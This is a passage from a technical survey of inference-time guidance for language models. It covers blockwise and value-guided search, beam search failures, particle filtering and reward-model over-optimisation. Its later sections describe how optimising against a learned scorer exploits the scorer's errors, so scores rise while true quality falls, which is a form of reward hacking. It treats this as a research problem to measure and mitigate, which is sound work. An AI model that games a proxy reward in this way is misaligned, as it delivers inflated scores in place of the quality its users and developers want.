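For the same number of candidates, short blocks always earn a higher reward. With four candidates, they beat best-of-16 while generating a quarter as much text. But the order reverses at equal divergence. At a bound of about 3 nats, whole responses earn 0.80 and 16-token blocks earn 0.68. The noise model predicts the same reversal. The reversal also reconciles these results with those of Mudgal and colleagues, who found that longer blocks did better at equal divergence.

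With 16 candidates each, blockwise methods took a little over three seconds per 100 tokens on one graphics processor, while best-of-$K$ took one second.

A larger concern is that the rewards in the table come from the same reward models that the value function learned to predict, so they measure how well the sampler optimised its target. The paper also reports win rates based on GPT-4o's separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. A guided reply won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower of the base model's two. The advantage for blocks is much smaller in these win rates.

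The clearest case is a simpler method that weights both objectives equally. On the weaker objective, the reward-model score was 1.12 for 16-token blocks with 16 candidates, against 0.71 for best-of-16, which selects among whole responses. But the win rates judged by GPT-4o were 57.6% for blocks and 57.0% for best-of-16. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance.

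RMOD had a larger lead when GPT-4o judged the replies. It won 59.1% of comparisons, while best-of-16 won 52.6% with a similar aim and 58.5% when it selected for helpfulness alone. In all the GPT-4o comparisons, best-of-$K$ used the reward models directly instead of the value function, so the scorer changed along with the block length. A method that needs a quarter as much text to reach the same optimised reward may therefore have a much smaller advantage for someone reading the replies.

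### When blocks are too short

The same paper tested more block lengths on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, with five objectives that included safety and truthfulness. With 16 candidates and replies of up to 128 tokens, blocks of 16 and 32 tokens improved the weakest objective most. Blocks of 4, 8 and 128 tokens did less well.

Noise alone cannot explain why the shortest blocks did worse. In the noise model, choosing the best of a fixed number of candidates raises the quality of the whole response in proportion to

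$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M + \sigma^2/s^2}},$$

where $M$ is the block length, $\sigma$ is the size of the scorer's error and $s$ is the variation in quality that one token contributes. This quantity always falls as $M$ grows. However noisy the scorer, the shortest blocks should give the highest reward when divergence is no concern, because the sampler gets more chances to select.

Something the model leaves out must therefore hurt very short blocks. The paper suggests that the value function is worse at predicting differences in future reward between very short continuations. That would fit the parity task, where the scorer was uninformative in the middle of a segment. Another possible cause is that many of the 16 four-token candidates are identical. Counting the distinct candidates at each block length would distinguish these explanations.

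### A larger model as the scorer

A language model can serve as a scorer without being trained to rate text. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, Chegini and Feizi (2026) guide a small language model with the probabilities that a much larger one assigns to its text. The small model samples several candidate chunks of a fixed length, the large model computes how likely each one is, and the sampler keeps the most likely. The large model generates no text, and it can score all the candidates in parallel.

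One version of the score is the large model's average log-probability per token. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model guided a 1.5-billion-parameter one on the MATH benchmark, this score worked much better on chunks than on complete solutions. With 50-token chunks, accuracy rose from 60.4% with 8 candidates to 68.2% with 32. With complete solutions, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of candidates grew. Chegini and Feizi graded both methods by whether the answer matched exactly, so the score itself could not inflate the measured accuracy.

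They conclude that the scorer is adequate and that the timing causes the failure, because by the end every candidate may already contain a mistake. That explains why choosing among complete solutions gains little, but not why more candidates make the results worse. They also found that the large model gives longer reasoning steps a higher average probability per token, even after the adjustment for length, which may be why. Fixed-length chunks remove this bias because all the candidates are equally long, whereas complete solutions vary in length. Chunks and complete solutions therefore differ in how fair the scores are as well as in when the sampler uses them.

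The length bias also complicates the earlier case for ending blocks at natural breaks. On the parity task, a natural break was the only place where the scorer could distinguish good text from bad. But natural breaks produce candidates of unequal length, and a scorer based on probabilities tends to score the longer ones higher. The better place to end a block depends on whether this bias is larger than the error from scoring text between breaks.

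The other version of the score subtracts the small model's average log-probability from the large model's. For chunks of equal length, this ranks candidates by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is the implicit value from the section on compounding errors. The small model is also the one being guided, so the ratio is consistent, apart from a small sampling adjustment that makes the small model favour its likelier tokens. A sampler that reweighted exactly by this ratio, either token by token or chunk by chunk, would reproduce the large model's output.

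Errors in the scorer therefore cannot compound here in the usual way, so chunk length must matter mainly because the number of candidates is limited and only the top one is kept. Accuracy was stable for chunks of 10 to 20 tokens on three benchmarks, and up to 50 tokens on MATH, but dropped sharply when each chunk was a complete solution. A few dozen samples are much more likely to include a good 20-token continuation than a good full solution. As the theory would suggest, a 7-billion-parameter model guided by a 72-billion-parameter one came within 0.4 percentage points of the larger model's own average accuracy.

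These results show that implicit values can also guide chunks well, at least when the values come from a large and capable model, although Liu and colleagues had found that explicit values worked better for chunks.

Chegini and Feizi also compared their method with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that scores natural reasoning steps. They chose chunk lengths so that the two scorers intervened about equally often. With 32 candidates, the probability ratio and the process reward model gave these accuracies:

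| Benchmark | Qwen pair, ratio | Qwen pair, reward model | Llama pair, ratio | Llama pair, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.5 | 92.3 | 83.9 | 77.3 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 69.8 | 46.2 | 46.8 |
| Minerva Math | 39.0 | 32.4 | 21.7 | 12.5 |

"Qwen pair" means the 1.5-billion model guided by the 32-billion one, and "Llama pair" means a 1-billion model guided by a 70-billion one. The ratio does as well as or better than the process reward model's search on most of the tests, and it doesn't require training a scorer. But the two methods differ in both their scorers and where they cut the text, so the result does not show that fixed-length chunks are better than steps. Equal numbers of interventions also do not mean equal computation, since the process reward model's search produced responses up to 80% longer on GSM8K.

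### Blocks of thousands of tokens

The best blocks can be longer for reasoning models, which write much longer texts. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best for guiding DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. The 2.5 million solutions in its training data contain over 30 billion tokens, or about 12,000 each, so a block is about a third of an average solution. The 16-token blocks that did well for chat were a sixteenth of a 256-token reply.

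The value model has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer. The sampler generates two continuations of each partial solution, then keeps the higher-scoring half of all the candidates, which is milder selection than keeping the best of 32. It chooses the answer by a vote over the finished solutions, weighted by the value model.

The paper tested the method on four sets of 30 competition problems, with a budget equal to 256 full solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Scoring blocks during generation gave an average accuracy of 45.7%. Writing 256 independent solutions and using the same value model only to weight the final vote gave 43.2%, and an unweighted vote gave 39.7%. Weighting the vote therefore accounted for 3.5 points of the 6-point improvement over unweighted voting, and guiding the blocks added the other 2.5. The reported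 uncertainties are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the size of the gain from guiding blocks is not well established.

The same comparison with other scorers shows how much the benefit depends on their quality.

| Scorer | Guided blocks, then weighted vote | Weighted vote only |
|---|---|---|
| Value model trained for this task | 45.7 | 43.2 |
| Reward model trained on the same data | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model | 41.6 | 41.2 |
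| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model | 40.2 | 39.8 |

Guiding blocks with the two process reward models added only 0.4 points. Both models have 7 billion parameters, more than the value model, but their developers trained them to score individual steps. Long blocks reduce the number of decisions a scorer can get wrong, but guidance still helps little if the scorer is unsuited to the task.

The advantage also shrank when the value model guided a stronger generator. With a 14-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64 solutions, guided search averaged 61.0% accuracy and simple voting 59.6%. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), guidance lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. The value model had learned from completions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its scores estimate whether that weaker model could finish a solution. The larger model may be able to finish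 partial solutions that the smaller one could not, so guided search can discard solutions that independent sampling would have kept.

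## When search discards good partial solutions

Step-level beam search keeps the few prefixes with the highest scores and drops the rest. Token-wise guidance makes an underrated prefix less likely, but beam search eliminates it if it falls below the cut. A prefix is good if the base model can still reach a correct answer from it. If beam search drops every good prefix at one step, it cannot recover, even if the scorer is accurate from then on. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it writes each solution independently, so a bad start spoils only one attempt.

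### How the losses add up

Suppose the search has a 3% chance at each step of discarding every good prefix it holds. The chance that it still has a good prefix is 74% after 10 steps ($0.97^{10}$), 54% after 20, and 30% after 40.

Suppose the base model solves the same problem in one attempt out of five. Six independent attempts include a correct solution 74% of the time, and 32 attempts do so 99.9% of the time. A ten-step search therefore beats five independent attempts and loses to seven. A wider beam lowers the 3% risk, but each extra independent attempt cuts the failure rate of repeated sampling by a fifth. If the search's risk falls more slowly than that, repeated sampling eventually overtakes it.

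Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They treat each score as the true value plus a bounded bias and a normally distributed error. A search that keeps one prefix goes wrong whenever some bad prefix outscores every good one. They derive a minimum probability of this error at each step, and the probabilities of avoiding it multiply across steps. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also more likely that a bad one scores high by chance.

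If a good prefix's true value is above that of its rivals by two standard deviations of the scorer's error, it outscores a single rival 92% of the time, all of 7 rivals 71% of the time, and all of 63 rivals only 38% of the time. Keeping more prefixes helps because the search then fails only if enough bad prefixes outscore every good one to fill the beam. A search that keeps the top 8 of these 64 candidates retains the good one about 79% of the time. In Joo and Klabjan's analysis, a wider beam makes the failure rarer but does not eliminate it.

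### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much this matters in practice. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They guided these models with two kinds of scorer, each initialized as a copy of the model it guided. One was a value function, trained on 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem, each labeled by whether it reached the right answer. The other was a process reward model, trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of step labels.

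At each step, the search sampled eight continuations of each of its $b$ prefixes and kept the best $b$ continuations, repeating this until it had $b$ finished solutions. Yu and colleagues compared its solve rate with that of $b$ independent solutions, averaging over three runs.

With one finished solution, the search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the search with the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had lost this lead by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-function search at 4 solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The pattern was the same for both language models.

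The table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath 7B by difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Each figure is the search's solve rate minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. For the "unseen" rows, Yu and colleagues excluded all problems at that level from the training data.

| Problems | Value function, 1 solution | Value function, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
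|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Unseen level 4 | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Unseen level 5 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search falls furthest behind on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare and search is supposed to help most. Leaving a level out of training made the deficit worse for both scorers. The effect was larger for the value function, which went from −23.9 to −32.8 on level 5, while the process reward model was already far behind on problems like those it had trained on.

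Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions makes the search look better than it is. To finish one solution, the search writes eight candidates for every step, roughly eight times as much text as one independent attempt. If both methods generated the same amount of text, the search's early lead would shrink and independent attempts would overtake it sooner. Yu and colleagues also found that keeping eight prefixes but sampling more continuations of each did not improve the solve rate and sometimes lowered it.

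### Where the search went wrong

A search can fail because the base model never writes a good continuation or because the scorer rejects the good ones. To separate these causes, Yu and colleagues examined value-function searches that kept 8 of 64 candidate partial solutions at each step. They completed every candidate several times and counted it as good if any completion reached the right answer. Rejection of good candidates accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and dataset.

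This test probably overstates how much the scorer contributes to search failures. It used 16 completions per candidate on MATH, or 1,024 for all 64 candidates but only 128 for the 8 that the search kept. A lucky success is therefore more likely among the discarded candidates, even if the scorer chose no worse than chance. A prefix that leads to the right answer only 1% of the time also counts as good if one of its completions succeeds, although discarding it barely reduces the search's chance of success.

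However, a second measurement supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues sampled up to 256 candidates for the first step alone. As the number grew, more problems had at least one good candidate, but the scorers kept a good one only slightly more often, and in some cases less often. Keeping up to 16 candidates narrowed the gap between the scorers and a perfect selector but did not close it. The failures clustered at steps where few candidates were good. This fits the calculation above, because a good prefix then has more bad candidates to outscore.

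The reversal may be larger or smaller in other systems. Both language models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and Yu and colleagues did not try larger scorers or more training data. They describe the Math-Shepherd labels as noisy, with some missing, and suspect this is why the process reward model did worse than the value function.

The solve rate also favors repeated sampling. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, which suits tasks where a program can check every attempt, such as formal proofs or code with tests. Someone who needs a single answer still has to choose one of the 32. Beam search produces less varied solutions, because all 32 can descend from a few early prefixes. This lowers its solve rate more than it lowers the quality of its best guess.

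### Results with stronger scorers

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a stronger pair of models and measured final-answer accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from the same family, scored them. The table gives average accuracy over 23 sets of mathematics problems.

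| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions | 72.7 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9 |
| Keeping 1 of 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 |
| Keeping 1 of 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |

Beam search was not significantly worse than best-of-8, but it generated much more text without improving the results. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help either. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the scorer failed to pick out many correct solutions even when they were complete.

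Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to the scorer's weakness on early steps. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problems unlike those in the scorer's training data. Even a perfect value function would show some decline with distance from the end. But an early ranking affects the whole search, whereas best-of-8 ranks only finished solutions.

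Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) got better results from guided search with the same scorer in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*. They tested DVTS, a variant of beam search that runs several separate searches in parallel, so one bad ranking cannot remove every good prefix. On 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64 samples, DVTS beat best-of-64 by 7.1 points when guiding Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it led by 2.4 points, which is small for 500 problems. They left out plain beam search, partly because an earlier comparison had found DVTS better at budgets above 16.

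In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) varied the scorer while keeping the search the same. They tested three language models on 5,975 questions on ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. A beam search of width $k$ sampled $k$ continuations of each of its $k$ prefixes and kept the $k$ highest-scoring of the $k^2$ candidates. A beam of width 4 raised the models' accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over unguided generation when the scorer was a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd data. When each model instead scored its own text by perplexity, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two.

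Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the scorer's noise. If the one correct candidate is better than the others by $\Delta$ and the scorer's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, they predict that search stops helping once the number of candidates exceeds

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

When $\Delta = 2\sigma$ and there are about 8 candidates, the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to score about as high as the correct one.

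The formula does not show that a larger pool makes selection worse than no selection. In the earlier calculation with the same $\Delta$, the good candidate scored highest among 64 candidates 38% of the time, while a random pick would find it 1.6% of the time. The success rate falls as the pool grows only because the formula includes just one correct candidate at every pool size. If correct candidates remain a fixed share of the pool, and the errors are equally large for all candidates, a larger pool always helps. The losses under perplexity therefore suggest that the scorer systematically scores some wrong steps too highly, perhaps because they are more predictable text.

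These studies suggest that a better scorer can remove most of search's disadvantage in final accuracy and sometimes turn it into an advantage, as it did with the long blocks in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They do not show whether the reversal in solve rate persists with a better scorer. Cinquin and colleagues report the solve rate only for independent samples, and Dalal and colleagues tested widths only up to 4, where Yu and colleagues had also often found search ahead.

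### An exact scorer can still mislead a search

A better scorer would not solve the whole problem. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search fails even though it uses the true value function. The base model writes $H$ binary tokens by fair coin flips, and the rewards are as follows, with figures for $H = 40$:

- A response that starts with 1 earns a tiny reward of $2^{-19}$, or about two millionths.
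- A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last 20 tokens are all 0.
- Every other response earns nothing.

After a first token of 0, the base model completes the response with 20 zeros about once in a million tries, so the value of that prefix is $2^{-20}$. The value after a 1 is $2^{-19}$, twice as high. These values stay the same for the first 20 tokens, because nothing the model writes there affects the reward. Beam search therefore ranks every prefix that starts with 1 above every prefix that starts with 0. Unless it can keep more than $2^{19}$ prefixes (about half a million), it discards every prefix that could lead to the full reward before the values start to change.

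A sampler that reweights each token by the same values picks 0 first a third of the time. If it does, any 1 in the second half of the response has value zero, so the sampler writes only zeros there and gets the full reward. Its average reward is about one third, roughly 170,000 times that of beam search. The chance of getting the full reward at least once in ten runs is 98%.

The value function averages reward over possible completions, so a rare excellent ending barely raises it. If each prefix were instead scored by the reward of its best completion, as Rashid and colleagues propose, beam search would find the full reward even with a width of one. But such scores are hard to learn from sampled completions, because the base model would almost never write the best one.

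Exponential rewards partly help because the ranking by exact value approaches the ranking by best completion as $\beta$ approaches zero. But Rohatgi and colleagues give a second case with the same structure in which $\beta$ is small, about 0.04 for 40 tokens, and responses that start with 1 earn a reward of one half. Beam search always earns one half in this case, while the target distribution averages about two thirds. They note that beam search earns more than sampling on other tasks, so neither method is always better for finding high rewards.

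### Choosing prefixes at random, weighted by score

The simplest remedy is to let some lower-scored prefixes survive. Yu and colleagues drew 8 of 64 candidates at random instead of keeping the top 8. They weighted each candidate by $\exp(v/T)$, where $v$ is its score and $T$ is a temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice depend less on the scores. Using DeepSeekMath 7B and the value function, they measured how much more often, in percentage points, at least one good prefix survived a selection step.

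| Problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Unseen level 4 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Unseen level 5 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

In the last column, an almost uniform random choice kept a good prefix more often than taking the scorer's top eight did. The choice is almost uniform because the scores estimate a probability, so they lie roughly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, the highest possible score gives a candidate only about 1.1 times the weight of the lowest. A likely reason for the result is that the top-scored prefixes resemble one another, so they tend to be wrong together. If a fifth of the candidates are good, eight independent random picks include at least one good candidate 83% of the time.

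These gains were measured at single selection steps, and the measure requires only that one good prefix survive. Choosing almost at random at every step would lose most of the scorer's benefit, and the search would be close to repeated sampling but use much more compute. The results are evidence against keeping only the top-scoring prefixes, but they do not show how much a complete search would improve.

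Yu and colleagues also tried completing each candidate once and scoring the finished solution with the same value function. This worked best when they ignored the prefix's score, which improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. Weighting the two scores equally lowered performance on MATH by 0.8 points. For a ten-step solution, the extra completions make the total generated text about five and a half times as long, because each candidate needs nine more steps at the first selection, eight at the second, and so on.

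### Allowing for the scorer's uncertainty

Random selection treats all scores as equally doubtful, but a scorer is often less reliable on unfamiliar text. Song, Ma and colleagues found in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) that process reward models are highly uncertain and score unreliably when a solution departs from their training data. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) reports that a larger search makes this worse because it reaches more unfamiliar prefixes, some of which get scores that are too high. Both papers propose searches that use an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty.

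Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, train a value function to estimate both the value of a prefix and the uncertainty of that estimate. They select prefixes with a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each candidate and favours the highest draws. A prefix with a low score can therefore still survive if the score is uncertain, but will probably be discarded if the scorer is confident.

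On GSM8K with Mistral 7B, this search solved 90.5% of problems at 16 samples, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. Repeated sampling solved 90.8%, so the method nearly eliminated the deficit but did not outperform repeated sampling. The method helped little on MATH, where the deficit is larger.

Joo and Klabjan address errors that similar prefixes share. Their method, maximin search, chooses the set of prefixes with the best total score after allowing for the worst error that the scorer could plausibly make on all of them together. If $q_i$ is 1 for each prefix that the search keeps and 0 for the others, it maximises

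$$\sum_i s_i q_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's score, $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two prefixes from 0 to 1, and $B$ sets how much error to allow for. For two identical prefixes, the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is 1.41. With $B = 0.5$, the search therefore prefers an unrelated second prefix to a copy of the first, unless its score is more than 0.29 lower.

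The penalty relies on the scorer making similar errors on similar text, so it doesn't protect against an error that affects unrelated prefixes alike. In experiments without retraining, maximin search improved on ordinary search with a process reward model by 17% to 35% on average. In 14 of 16 settings, it outperformed all the alternatives, including methods that score only finished solutions.

### Particle methods

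Puri and colleagues replace the cut with resampling, in a method known as particle filtering. It maintains a fixed number of unfinished solutions, called particles, and repeats three operations:

1. The base model extends every particle by one step.
2. The process reward model scores the extended particles.
3. The sampler draws the same number of particles from this set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores.

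High-scored particles tend to be copied and low-scored ones tend to disappear, but any particle can survive. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64 samples.

| Base model | One solution | Best of 64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
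| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Puri and colleagues estimate that particle filtering needs a sixteenth to a quarter as many samples as DVTS to reach the same accuracy. For example, 8 particles did as well as a DVTS budget of 128 with Llama 3.1 8B. The gains are large for the Llama models but 2 points or less for the Qwen models, which could be chance on 500 problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, particle filtering solved one or two more problems than DVTS with every model.

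In the case where beam search fails with exact values, particle filtering weighted by those values would start about 21 of 64 particles with 0, while a beam of 64 soon holds none. But the weights that Puri and colleagues use do not target $\pi^*$. To do that, a particle's weight at each step should be its new value divided by its previous one, because the earlier resampling has already accounted for the previous value. They use the exponential of the current score $\hat r$ without this correction, so with many particles the method samples approximately from

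$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{t} \hat r(x, y_{1:t})\Big),$$

where $t$ counts steps. A prefix that the scorer overrates for several steps in a row therefore gains an advantage at each one.

Resampling can also lose good prefixes by chance. If one good particle scores 0.5 and 63 bad ones score 0.9, the good one survives a round of resampling 49% of the time. Even with equal scores, it would survive only 64% of the time. The sampler cannot recover a particle it has dropped. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that particle methods lack performance guarantees for a finite amount of computation, and they leave open whether these methods can match the guarantees of a sampler that returns to earlier prefixes.

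## What happens when a scorer is optimised too hard

Best-of-$K$ scores each response only once it is finished, so it never discards a good beginning, and scoring errors cannot build up from one token to the next. But picking the highest-scoring response out of many favours those that the scorer overrates. If $K$ is large enough, the result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

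### Selecting for noise

Suppose the true quality of the base model's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 picks a response that scores about 2.5 above the mean. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that gain on average, so the chosen response is only about 1.25 better than the average response.

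In general, if quality and error both average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

In this case, more samples always improve quality, though slowly. Best-of-1,000 picks a response that scores 4.6 but is actually 2.3 better than average. The gap between score and true quality widens as samples are added. Quality can fall only if the errors are occasionally enormous or depend on the response in a harmful way.

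### Rare, enormous errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of selecting responses by score. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly all extremely high scores then come from extreme errors.

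For example, if the error follows Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed case, instead of the normal distribution above, the average true quality is about 1.0 at a score of 3, 0.4 at a score of 10, and 0.04 at a score of 100. With the normal error, it would be 5 at a score of 10.

Limiting the KL divergence from the base model does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that, when scores are heavy-tailed, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small divergence. In the same example, about one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that share to one in 1,500 increases the average score by 1 and adds less than 0.01 nats of divergence, while true quality stays almost the same.

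Real reward models do not seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores also found only small gains, in text that the base model would almost never write. Heavy tails could still exist among sequences that the search missed.

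### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors can also lower quality if they are larger for some responses than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for responses whose quality is above 1 or below −1, but adds normal error with a variance of 4 for those in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality.

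Keeping only the responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Keeping only those above 3 gives 0.34, because most of them are mediocre responses whose scores are inflated by error. At very high thresholds the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better mediocre responses need less error to pass. With either limit, quality stays bounded, whereas independent light-tailed error would let it grow indefinitely.

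### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They could then select responses with a small scorer and use the gold model to find each one's "true" score.

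As $K$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $K = 1{,}000$, and then ran best-of-60,000 to test it. The prediction held up.

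The gain peaks where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its value there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It falls back to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the divergence. The table shows this for a scorer whose gain peaks at a divergence of 4 nats.

| Responses sampled ($K$) | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 64% |
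| 16 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

The divergence of best-of-$K$ grows only with the logarithm of $K$, so a developer can set $K$ several times higher than the peak and lose little. Stopping early also loses little, since 16 samples give 90% of the gain.

Larger scorers did better, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the scorer's size. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

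The size of the model being guided mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because its responses were already better without it. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between the learned score and the gold score was nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the small scorer rated "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which it rated almost four times as high as the sponge but the gold model rated well below it. Among 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, which even the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model is also a learned scorer, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want, as the paper acknowledges.

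They argue that independent noise cannot explain the decline, since it would only slow the gain. They mainly attribute the decline to selection leading to responses unlike the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a scorer may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that the errors probably depend on quality.

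Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn higher scores from the scorers, and the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits the win rates of methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$K$ for the same improvement, and also for the same amount of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. Their caution also applies to the comparisons of token-wise and block-level guidance at equal divergence. Those comparisons show which method improves more per nat, but two methods at 5 nats may have exploited the scorer's errors to very different degrees.

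### Averaging several scorers

If different scorers make different mistakes, averaging them should cancel some of the errors. In the first example, best-of-16 gained 1.25 with one scorer. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise this gain to 1.61, out of a possible 1.77. But if half of each scorer's error variance is shared with the others, averaging five would raise it to 1.40, and averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 1.44.

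In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the errors of real scorers overlap. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16. Models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top choice much lower than that model did, while models from the same run scored it higher than those from other runs. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore share many errors.

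On a summarisation task, best-of-$K$ with a single 3-billion-parameter scorer beat ordinary samples 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five scorers from the same pretraining run raised the win rate to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. A separate language model, not trained on the preference data, also rated the ensembles above single scorers.

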